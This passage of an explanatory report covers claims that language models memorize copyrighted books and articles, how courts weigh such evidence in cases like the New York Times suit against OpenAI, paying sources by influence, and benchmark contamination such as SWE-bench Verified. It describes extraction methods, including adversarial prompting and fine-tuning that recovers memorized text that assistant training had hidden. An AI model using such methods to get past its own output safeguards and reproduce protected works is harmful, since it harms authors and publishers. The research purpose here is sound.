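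In the third analysis, the researchers tested whether summaries that share more with their excerpts lead to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were close to zero. This is good evidence that the summaries did not cause the long matches, though Cooper had never suggested they did. It is weaker evidence about the short matches, because the researchers used only the length of the longest match for each excerpt, not how many matches there were.

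Another of their results answers the leakage objection better. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the excerpt it had been asked to write. A summary of one scene is unlikely to supply the wording of another, so the model had probably memorized those passages. These out-of-place matches also make the output less useful as a substitute for the book, since a reader would need the original to find the matching fragments and put them in order.

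Fine-tuning brought out many long memorized passages, including more than two-thirds of *Coraline*. But the 85–90% figures also count short matches that may not reflect memorization, so they may overstate how much text was memorized.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the models probably trained on complete pirated books, not just on excerpts from the web. They searched two web corpora for the 50 longest matches from each book, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words did not appear there verbatim. When they ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% were missing, so most of the long passages were on the web in some form. The rest may have been on pages these corpora left out. They also found 80 of the 81 books in two large pirated collections, but popular books would be there whether or not a developer had used them.

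### Questions to ask of an extraction claim

The dispute suggests five questions for anyone who reads or makes such a claim:

1. How long are the individual matches? A total can look impressive when every match in it is weak, so researchers should report the distribution of lengths and how much of the total comes from matches of at least 50 tokens.
2. What did the prompt contain? The opening line of a book gives away little about its later chapters, while a detailed summary of each scene gives away names, events and phrases. Any web pages that the product fetched are part of the prompt too.
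3. What does the same procedure produce from texts the model can't have seen? This is called a negative control, and it needs the same kind of prompt, number of attempts and matching rule. A later book by the same author is usually best. Arthur Conan Doyle won't write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a test of his work has to use other recent mysteries and make a more cautious claim.
4. How many attempts did the researchers make, and did they report all of them? A coincidence with a 1% chance of appearing in one answer has a 63% chance of appearing in at least one of 100.
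5. How much did it cost? Cost has no bearing on whether the model memorized the text, but it affects how likely ordinary users are to obtain it. The Whack-a-Mole experiments generated the equivalent of about 24,300 books. Cooper estimated that GPT-4o's share alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 for each book tested.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Models do not memorize most of what they train on. In the Wikipedia test, OLMo 2 32B completed fewer than 1% of the 50-token passages, although all of them were in its training data. Cooper and colleagues also tested a fourth book from Llama 3.1's training data, *Killer Instinct*, and only one of its passages scored above the threshold. An investigator who didn't know what was in the corpus might have concluded that Meta never used the book.

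A model may also have memorized text that the product built on it will not output. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so the 4.0% extracted from it reflects when it stopped rather than how much it had memorized. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it would have quoted.

Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after Meta trained it to act as an assistant. The original version reached 92% coverage, with stretches of up to 2,680 words. The assistant version reached between 10.5% and 24.5%, but fine-tuning it on Murakami's novels raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The coverage measure has the faults that Cooper described, but the long stretches from the original version show that the assistant training had mostly hidden memorized text instead of removing it.

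A different prompt, more attempts or access to token probabilities might therefore succeed where an earlier test failed.

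## Using traces as evidence in copyright disputes

Authors who sue a developer don't have to rely on extraction alone, because a court can order the developer to open its files. What they need to find there depends on the legal question:

| Legal question | Technical claim it needs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the work in order to train? | Presence | The corpus, download records, admissions |
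| Do the weights contain a copy? | Memorization | Long extracted passages, with controls |
| Does an output infringe? | Resemblance, plus access to the work | A comparison of the texts, and proof that the work was in the corpus or that the product fetched it |
| Did the copying harm the market for the work? | Influence at most, and often none of the four | Sales, web traffic, licensing deals |
| How much does the developer owe? | Presence, work by work | A count of registered works |

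A copyright claim about a model's output needs evidence that the developer had access to the original work, because copyright law lets two people write the same sentence independently. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the main cases against OpenAI in New York, let authors proceed with claims about ChatGPT's outputs. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he ruled that at that early stage the authors only had to allege that OpenAI had access to their books and that the outputs were based on those books.

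Stein has held that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. A chatbot that reports the collapse of the Harrow Lane culvert in its own words therefore doesn't infringe the newspaper's report, even if the report was its only source.

### How courts find out what a developer copied

Most of the evidence that particular works were in training data has come from documents. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company's records showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, the exception in US law that permits some unlicensed copying, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. To qualify, a book had to be on the list of downloaded files, but its author did not have to show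 that a model had memorized it.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* depended on a comparison of texts. Ross built a legal search engine using questions and answers from a contractor, who had written them with the help of Thomson Reuters' database, Westlaw. Westlaw's editors summarize points from court opinions in short headnotes. A question's resemblance to a headnote was weak evidence of copying by itself, because both might have taken their wording from the same opinion. Judge Stephanos Bibas therefore looked for questions that closely followed the headnote but not the opinion, and in February 2025 he found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The opinions served as a control, as later books by the same authors do in extraction research. Bibas also rejected Ross's fair use defence, mainly because Ross was developing a substitute for Westlaw. An appeals court ruled on the case in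 September 2026, and OpenAI is now arguing that its training differs from Ross's.

Neither judge needed membership inference, which is fortunate given how unreliable its false positive rates are for commercial models.

When the corpus is too large or too secret to hand over, the two sides agree on an inspection protocol. Authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to one in September 2024. Their lawyers and experts could examine the training data at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but could not copy training text into them.

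An inspection like this depends on the developer's equipment and cooperation. In the New York case, OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines (isolated, software-simulated computers) to search its data. In November 2024, after the publishers' team had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. The publishers told the court that OpenAI had recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so they could no longer use it to show where their articles had gone. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. The protocol also provides no proof that the files on the computer are the ones OpenAI trained on, so the lawyers rely on the penalties for misleading a court.

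The inspectors then need a rule for what counts as a copy. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) describes the rule used by the New York Times and the Daily News group. They ask for judgment only on articles that have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in the defendants' copy and also share a run of 16 words with it. They remove quoted material first, so that two reports of the same speech don't match because of shared quotations.

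Changing one word in a 500-word article breaks up to three of its 498 three-word sequences, so a copy could differ in 33 scattered words and still pass the first test. That standard is much stricter than the five-word matches in the Whack-a-Mole dispute and would be hard for an independently written article to meet.

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, uses a different rule for revised articles. At least 80% of the article's words must appear in the copy, and the two texts must have a Jaccard similarity above 50%. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. The second condition excludes very long pages, which can meet the first condition just because they contain most common words. For example, if a page with 2,000 distinct words contains 90 of an article's 100 distinct words, it meets the 80% threshold,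 but the Jaccard similarity is only 90/2,010, or about 4%.

These rules can match a reprint instead of the newspaper's own page. That is a serious problem for an influence claim but a smaller one in a copyright dispute, because someone who copies a reprint has still copied the work.

The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that 6.3 million of these were used in training, which leaves about 4.5 million with no evidence of copying. The publishers also have documents showing that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. OpenAI obtained it under a licence that limited its use to non-commercial language research and education. Obtaining the corpus does not prove that OpenAI trained on it, and OpenAI denies that it fine-tuned GPT-3 on it.

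### Twenty million chats

In April 2025 a federal panel combined a dozen similar cases against OpenAI and sent them to Judge Stein. Much of the argument since then has been about stored ChatGPT conversations, which could show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles for actual users.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with users' identities removed. OpenAI had offered to search the chats itself and produce the relevant ones. Wang noted in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that a California court had ordered Anthropic to produce its entire sample of five million records in a case brought by music publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI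 President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles.

OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works in the 20 million chats. That is 1.2 per million chats. OpenAI reported the count in its September motion, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and again in October in docket entry 2207. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases for authors, labels that filing as OpenAI's argument.

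OpenAI also reports what the publishers' experts found:

| Whose expert | Rate, as OpenAI reports it | Per million chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| The New York Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 |

These rates probably don't measure the same thing, though OpenAI presents them as similarly tiny. The publishers' experts presumably searched for their own clients' articles, so adding their rates makes more sense than comparing them. The sum is 1.4 per million, close to OpenAI's figure. A rate of 0.02 per million would be less than half of one chat in the set of 20 million, so at least some of the experts must have used a larger set.

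### What the rate leaves open

If the 20 million chats were a random sample of all ChatGPT conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of reproductions would be about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. Even a low rate can mean many reproductions, because OpenAI had stored tens of billions of chats, according to Tobitt in *Press Gazette*. At 1.2 per million, every 10 billion chats would contain about 12,000 reproductions.

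The sample may not be representative. It came from the consumer chats that OpenAI had kept, and people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely than others to delete their conversations. If users deleted 10% of all chats, and reproductions were ten times as common in those as in the rest, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 12, or about 2.3 per million, nearly double the sample's rate of 1.2.

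Nobody outside OpenAI can check such assumptions, because the chats no longer exist. In May 2025, Judge Wang wrote that the publishers' evidence suggested a significant volume of deletions, and she ordered the company to stop deleting chats (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). OpenAI then offered to sample the chats marked for deletion to see whether they contained more paywall evasion than others. The publishers objected that the plan would not produce statistically reliable results (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court*).

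The choice of denominator matters as much as the sample. Most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news, and including their chats lowers the rate without showing how the product behaves when someone asks for an article. Before the publishers had the logs, their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled chats, or 200 to 1,200 chats, would contain relevant information, according to a letter from OpenAI (2025). If the estimate was right, and all 24 reproductions were among those chats, ChatGPT reproduced an article in 2% to 12% of them. This calculation is rough, but it is more relevant to the dispute than the rate across all sampled chats.

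The count also depends on what the expert accepted as a match. OpenAI doesn't give a minimum length for a match in the 24 cases it reports. The longest verbatim passages it mentions are 29 and 43 words, while extraction research usually requires about 37. A loose rule would count stock phrases, while a strict verbatim rule would miss a long passage with a word changed in every line. Such a passage could still infringe because copyright law does not require an exact copy.

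Even a correct match is not evidence about the model's weights if ChatGPT fetched the article or the user pasted it in. But a fetched article could support an infringement claim about the output just as well as a memorized one.

The experts also prompted the models themselves. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproductions in more than 68,000 outputs. With a sample of that size, the true share could still be as high as 0.42%, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million works. The same expert then used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text.

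Three of the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, including on models that OpenAI has never released. By OpenAI's account, they recovered text from fewer than 2.6% of their clients' works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works. OpenAI emphasizes how small these percentages are, but if the share for The New York Times alone is close to 2.6%, that would be more than 150,000 articles. These studies are better evidence of memorization than the chat logs, which better show what users received.

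### Where the New York case stands

On September 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence. The next day, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on November 6 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). As of mid-November, he had not ruled on the requests for summary judgment.

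The publishers have not yet asked for summary judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs because, they say, the court must first decide on their request to punish the company for deleting chats. In that request, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), they ask the court to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their articles, or would have shown it if OpenAI had preserved and produced them properly. They also want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. If Stein grants the request, the rate of 1.2 per million may hardly matter, because the court's finding would replace it. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

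The news site Raw Story sued OpenAI for removing copyright information from its articles before training on them. A judge dismissed the suit in November 2024, partly because she considered it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce one of the site's articles. An appeals court set aside the dismissal on December 4, 2026 (Raw Story, 2026).

The New York publishers make a similar claim, which requires proof that the removal would help or conceal infringement. OpenAI's expert reviewed all 68 alleged reproductions in the two sides' opening expert reports, which covered 108 million chats. The expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68. If so, most of the reproductions would not have concealed infringement.

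To assess market harm, OpenAI's expert economist compared individual users' visits to the publishers' sites with their adoption of ChatGPT and found no effect. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts criticized this analysis but offered no data analysis of their own. The publishers reply that the defendants have to prove the absence of harm, according to a summary of their brief in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

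They also argue that AI-written articles will flood the market for news, and calculate that OpenAI's models could write a million 500-word articles for about $6,800. This harm doesn't require any output to resemble a particular article, so comparing texts can't detect it. Linking it to the copying would require an influence claim about a very large group of documents, based on how well the models could write news if OpenAI had left out the publishers' articles.

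Damages depend partly on which works were in the training data. Under US law, a copyright owner can claim at least $750 for each infringed work, whatever the actual loss. For 6.3 million articles, the minimum would be about $4.7 billion. If the court instead counted each newspaper issue as one work, and an issue contained 100 articles, the minimum would fall to about $47 million. OpenAI disputes how the works should be counted, who owns millions of the articles, and whether the publishers registered them properly.

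### Do the weights contain a copy?

If a model's weights are themselves a copy of a book, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if nobody prompts it for the text. US courts have not decided whether weights are such a copy. They have rejected the broader argument that a model infringes every work in its training data simply because it was trained on that data.

Two European courts reached opposite results within a week in November 2025. In Munich, the German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, even though they were stored as probabilities. OpenAI has appealed.

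Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Its remaining argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal.

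The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had nine texts that the model produced with little prompting. The London court found that the model stored none of the works at issue, and it did not have to decide what would follow if someone had extracted one. The courts also applied different laws to different kinds of model.

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to ask how easily someone can get a work out of a model. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases.) Under the US Copyright Act, a copy must be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. A file can meet this test even if nobody can read it directly, as a compressed photograph does. Microsoft Word can produce every sentence in *Hamlet*, but it does not contain a copy of the play, because the user would have to type in the whole text.

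They place models between these two cases, and whether the weights contain a copy depends on the book. Llama 3.1 70B can produce the first *Harry Potter* novel from a short opening passage, the same way every time, so they think a court would probably find a copy in its weights. They tried a similar procedure with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which the court record in *Kadrey v. Meta* shows was in the training data. The model named some of the characters but wrote a different story. They conclude that, as far as current methods can detect, the weights contain no copy of that book in any meaningful legal sense.

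The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces only once in thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think such a model probably does not contain a copy of the work. Otherwise, they argue, it would also have to contain every other text it might have written, and there are more of those than atoms in the observable universe. But they acknowledge that a memorized passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 when each alternative has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The argument that the model could have written anything does not explain this difference.

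The way the software picks tokens makes this harder. Beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and returns the most probable, may produce that 1-in-1,000 passage every time. Whether the weights count as a copy would then depend on the software used to run them. A better extraction method could also make a model count as a copy years after its release, even if its weights hadn't changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer may change as methods improve. A judge deciding one case may be able to tolerate that, but a developer would find it difficult to know whether a model is legal to publish.

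Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, discuss a stricter test, under which any chance above zero of reproducing a work makes the model a copy of it. Since a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, they add that the chance must be high enough to rule out coincidence. With that condition, the test is close to the scientific definition of memorization, and it would cover far more works than a test based on how easily a work can be extracted.

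A copy in the weights would not automatically make the developer liable. A court could still treat it as fair use, or as too trivial to matter if the product's filters make the text practically unreachable. The second defence would help companies that keep their weights private more than those that publish them. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models worse, but think a strict reading of the law would require it. A court could also order a developer to destroy an infringing model, and it may be impossible to just remove a single book from the weights.

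### Paying sources by influence

Some people hope that tracing could replace these disputes with royalties. A developer would set aside part of its revenue and divide it among sources according to their measured influence on the answers:

payment to a source = pool × (influence of the source / total influence of all sources)

Leaving out one source at a time would be a poor way to set each source's share of revenue, because duplicates would each have an influence of zero. If a chatbot earned 6 cents from an answer about a flood, and could have learned the facts from either a newspaper's report or a reprint, nobody would get paid, because removing either copy would leave the other.

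The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this. It adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each source its average contribution. Half the time the report comes first and contributes 6 cents, and half the time the reprint has already contributed them, so each gets 3 cents. Unfortunately, a website could then earn money by republishing other people's work. If nine sites reprint the report, the newspaper's share falls to 0.6 cents, and each site gets the same amount. The developer could treat all ten pages as one source and pay whoever owns the text, but measuring influence cannot identify the owner, so the developer would have to find out another way.

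The computation is also impractical for a whole corpus, since an exact calculation for only 20 sources could require over a million models, one for each combination. Approximations need less computation, but rankings of the same text blocks barely agreed between training runs, so a writer's income could depend on the random seed. Payments based on influence methods would also go to writers whose documents have little to do with the answer, such as TrackStar's passage about the wrong Alemayehu.

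Services that already pay publishers or artists base the payments on things that are easier to measure than a training document's effect on a model. ProRata, which runs a search engine on licensed articles, offered publishers half its revenue and split it according to how much each fetched article contributed to an answer. Perplexity's Comet Plus, announced in August 2025, counted visits, citations in search answers and actions by AI agents. Adobe paid a bonus to photographers whose pictures it had used to train its Firefly image generator, based on how many images they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. These measures can at least be audited, since a publisher can check a count of citations against its own records.

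Developers object that each source contributes almost nothing. OpenAI told The New York Times that, "like any single source", its content did not contribute meaningfully to training, according to Jane Friedman's *OpenAI hits back at the New York Times*. Attribution decay gives this some support, at least for image generators. Even a simple split by length would pay very little. If a developer with a corpus the size of Olmo 3's divided $1 billion this way, a newspaper with a million 1,000-token articles would get about $180,000, or 18 cents per article. The New York Times spends close to $2 billion a year producing about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content at internet scale is impossible in any case, while the talent agency Creative Artists Agency argues in its own brief that training licences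 are workable.

Authors raise a different objection, that copyright lets them refuse permission or name their own price, whether or not their work turned out to be useful. Measuring sources one at a time would undervalue newspapers as a group, since a model might need some newspapers but no particular one. Payment by influence would also cover things that copyright doesn't protect. If the flood report's only effect was to teach the model that a culvert collapsed, the newspaper would receive royalties for a fact it doesn't own.

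An article's low influence on a model can help the publishers in court. They argue that OpenAI and Microsoft had no justification for copying their articles, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalize. If Stein accepts this, low influence would weaken the companies' case for copying an article without permission, even though it also makes the article nearly worthless in a royalty scheme.

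## Checking whether a benchmark score rests on leaked test questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and developers quote their models' benchmark scores when they release them. Many of the questions are on public websites, so they easily end up in training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. Showing that a work was in the training corpus may be enough to win a copyright case, but showing that test questions were there doesn't prove that they raised a model's score. A question may have appeared only once among trillions of tokens and taught the model nothing useful, or the model may have been able to answer it anyway. Most contamination tests check only whether questions leaked, not whether the leak affected the score.

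### Searching the corpus for the questions

An investigator who has the training corpus can search it for every test question, using an index like the one behind OLMoTrace. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that such a search of DCLM-baseline, a large web corpus, flagged 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. Some matches may be harmless, because a page can contain the wording of a question without its answer.

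A search for matching words also misses much leaked test content. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists paraphrases, translations, blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the ways test content reaches a corpus. For example, a forum post explaining the answer to a test question may share almost no words with the question itself.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They compared benchmark questions with 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its post-training data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. Ai2 had already tried to filter out benchmark questions, but for 77.5% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site Codeforces, at least one of the 100 closest matches was the same problem, often reworded.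 The share was 28.4% when the team counted only the closest match, so a contamination rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many matches the researchers checked.

Researchers found an equivalent in training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises. Most of these are probably not leaks in the ordinary sense, because programmers everywhere write the same simple functions independently.

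### Testing the model without its corpus

Investigators who have only token probabilities can test whether the model prefers the published order of the questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, cite work by Oren and others from 2023 among the tests that alter a benchmark in ways like this. A simple version works as follows:

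1. Compute the probability that the model gives to the benchmark's text with the questions in their published order.
2. Shuffle the questions 999 times and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Find where the published order ranks among the 1,000.

If the model never trained on the file, an arbitrary published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, as in the rank test with canaries. The test needs enough questions. Five questions have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't be below 1/120.

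Many benchmarks list their questions by topic or difficulty, and a model may assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one even if the benchmark file was not in its training data. The test also fails to detect questions that appeared in the training data one at a time, such as in a shuffled fine-tuning set or a forum discussion, because the model could not have learned the benchmark's order from them.

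*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) puts example questions in the prompt and measures how the model's confidence changes. Examples usually raise confidence when the model has not trained on the dataset, but may lower confidence when it has.

An investigator who can see only the model's answers can give it half a question and ask for the rest, or ask for the canary string that some benchmark creators put in their files. A long, exact completion is good evidence that the model was trained on the question, subject to the usual checks on extraction. If the model fails either test, that proves little, because it may have learned the answer from a discussion of the question or from a repost without the canary.

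### Old questions, new questions and a correction

Comparing scores on old and newly written questions also requires only the model's answers, and it measures the score itself. *Language model developers should report* (2024) describes such a test of GPT-4, whose result on Codeforces problems OpenAI had claimed was uncontaminated. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. A gap like this can reveal leaks by any route, including translations and discussions of the questions. It also reflects any difference in difficulty, which matters more when the gap is smaller than this one.

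Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions leaked. To find out how much easier or harder those questions are, the investigator also tests a model that saw none of the 500:

| Model | 100 leaked questions | 400 other questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under suspicion | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| Model that saw none | 75% | 65% | 67% |

The suspected model does 20 points better on the leaked questions. But the clean model does 10 points better on them too, so they are easier. That leaves an excess of 10 points on a fifth of the test:

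inflation = 0.2 × [(90 − 70) − (75 − 65)] = 2 points

The corrected score is 72%. Dropping the leaked questions would give 70%, which is too low because it removes easy questions as well as the effect of the leak. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants leaderboards to publish leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be more useful if leaderboards also published a clean model's score on the same subset.

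The two-point estimate is also rough. If the four percentages vary independently, the standard error of the 10-point excess is about 6 points, so the 95% interval for the inflation runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points. Averaging over many clean models would narrow the interval, but clean models of similar ability are hard to find.

Leaked questions can be harder than the rest, too. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Larger puzzles were more likely to have copies. If larger puzzles are also harder, a plain comparison of scores on copied and uncopied puzzles would hide some or all of any gain from training on the copies.

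The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely reason. That is plausible, but the previous stage had raised the score from 18% to 28.4%, although they found no copies in it. Ordinary training could therefore easily account for another 4.5 points.

### How much leaked questions raise scores

Controlled experiments avoid this ambiguity by deliberately adding test questions to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on half of each benchmark, with worked answers from a stronger model, then tested it on both halves. They repeated the experiment with reworded questions. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries.

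| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Reworded: trained half / other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

The MuSR result shows that the correction above measures only how much more a model gains on leaked questions than on unleaked ones. Training on half the mysteries raised the score on the other half just as much, so comparing the two halves would show almost no inflation in a score that had risen by 21 points. The model had apparently learned how to solve MuSR's kind of mystery. It hardly improved on True Detective, another mystery benchmark, so it had not become much better at solving mysteries in general.

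The team also tried a smaller dose, 500 reworded MuSR questions among 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on the half of the benchmark it had seen in reworded form, while a copy fine-tuned only on clean examples scored 50.0% on the whole benchmark. The paper's text gives the gap as 12 points, but the scores in its table differ by 16.4. Spiesberger and colleagues call this dose realistic, but they derived it from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many equivalents elsewhere, and they found no copies of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Their comparison of half the test with the whole also doesn't account for any difference in difficulty between the halves.

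Leaks in fine-tuning can have a large effect even without rewording. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.27% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. The score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.67% to 40.00%, but the score on another competition stayed at 77.50%. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave an average of 61.18%, higher than fine-tuning with the leaked benchmarks.

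A leak in pretraining seems to need far more copies to raise a score. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores barely changed with up to ten copies and rose sharply at around 100, which would be about 2% of the largest model's training text. Yet with one copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss on the test than the team estimated any amount of training on uncontaminated text could achieve. A check based on loss could therefore detect a leak that had not raised the score.

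These models had mostly learned the exact text. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model solved at most 0.04% of them, however many copies it had trained on. With 1,000 copies, switching from greedy decoding to random sampling cut the score by a factor of 40. But models this small can't solve competition problems anyway, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a leak would help a model that can already do some of the mathematics.

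*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models on four older benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, after calibrating its measure of contamination on models trained on a known amount of leaked questions. Contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts and rarely changed their ranking. A customer choosing between two of those models can therefore usually still use the ranking, but an inflated score of 80% doesn't show that a model can do 80% of that kind of task.

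### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models could fix software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets the code and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

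OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as one reason. It describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. OpenAI chose problems that models struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of its 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% in *SWE-bench Verified*.

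Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct fixes, while the other reason, exposure in training, can raise them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns, and found that all three could recall some fixes or problem descriptions. In the strongest published example, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix from the problem's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that the fix deleted. That comment was in the project's public code before the fix, so quoting it shows that Claude knew the file but is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

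GPT-5 had access to the correct fix during the questioning and could have revealed parts of it. OpenAI used another model to check for this. The same procedure found much less on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and never found a complete fix, so the questioning itself probably did not produce the matches.

The two problems interact, because a model that has memorized a project's history can pass an unfair test that other models would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning identified roughly which release of the Django web framework had introduced it. If exposure explains all 31 solutions, it added 6.2 points to the score through those problems alone. OpenAI gives no estimate of the total effect. Deleting the benchmark's own files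 from the training data would not have kept the model from learning about `edit_only`, since Django's release notes are public.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had less leakage, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken as well.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and an earlier review for the group by Brand and Denain rated its contamination risk "High". When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix during the test. A score inflated that way would not show whether the model had trained on the fix.

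### A research test with a published answer

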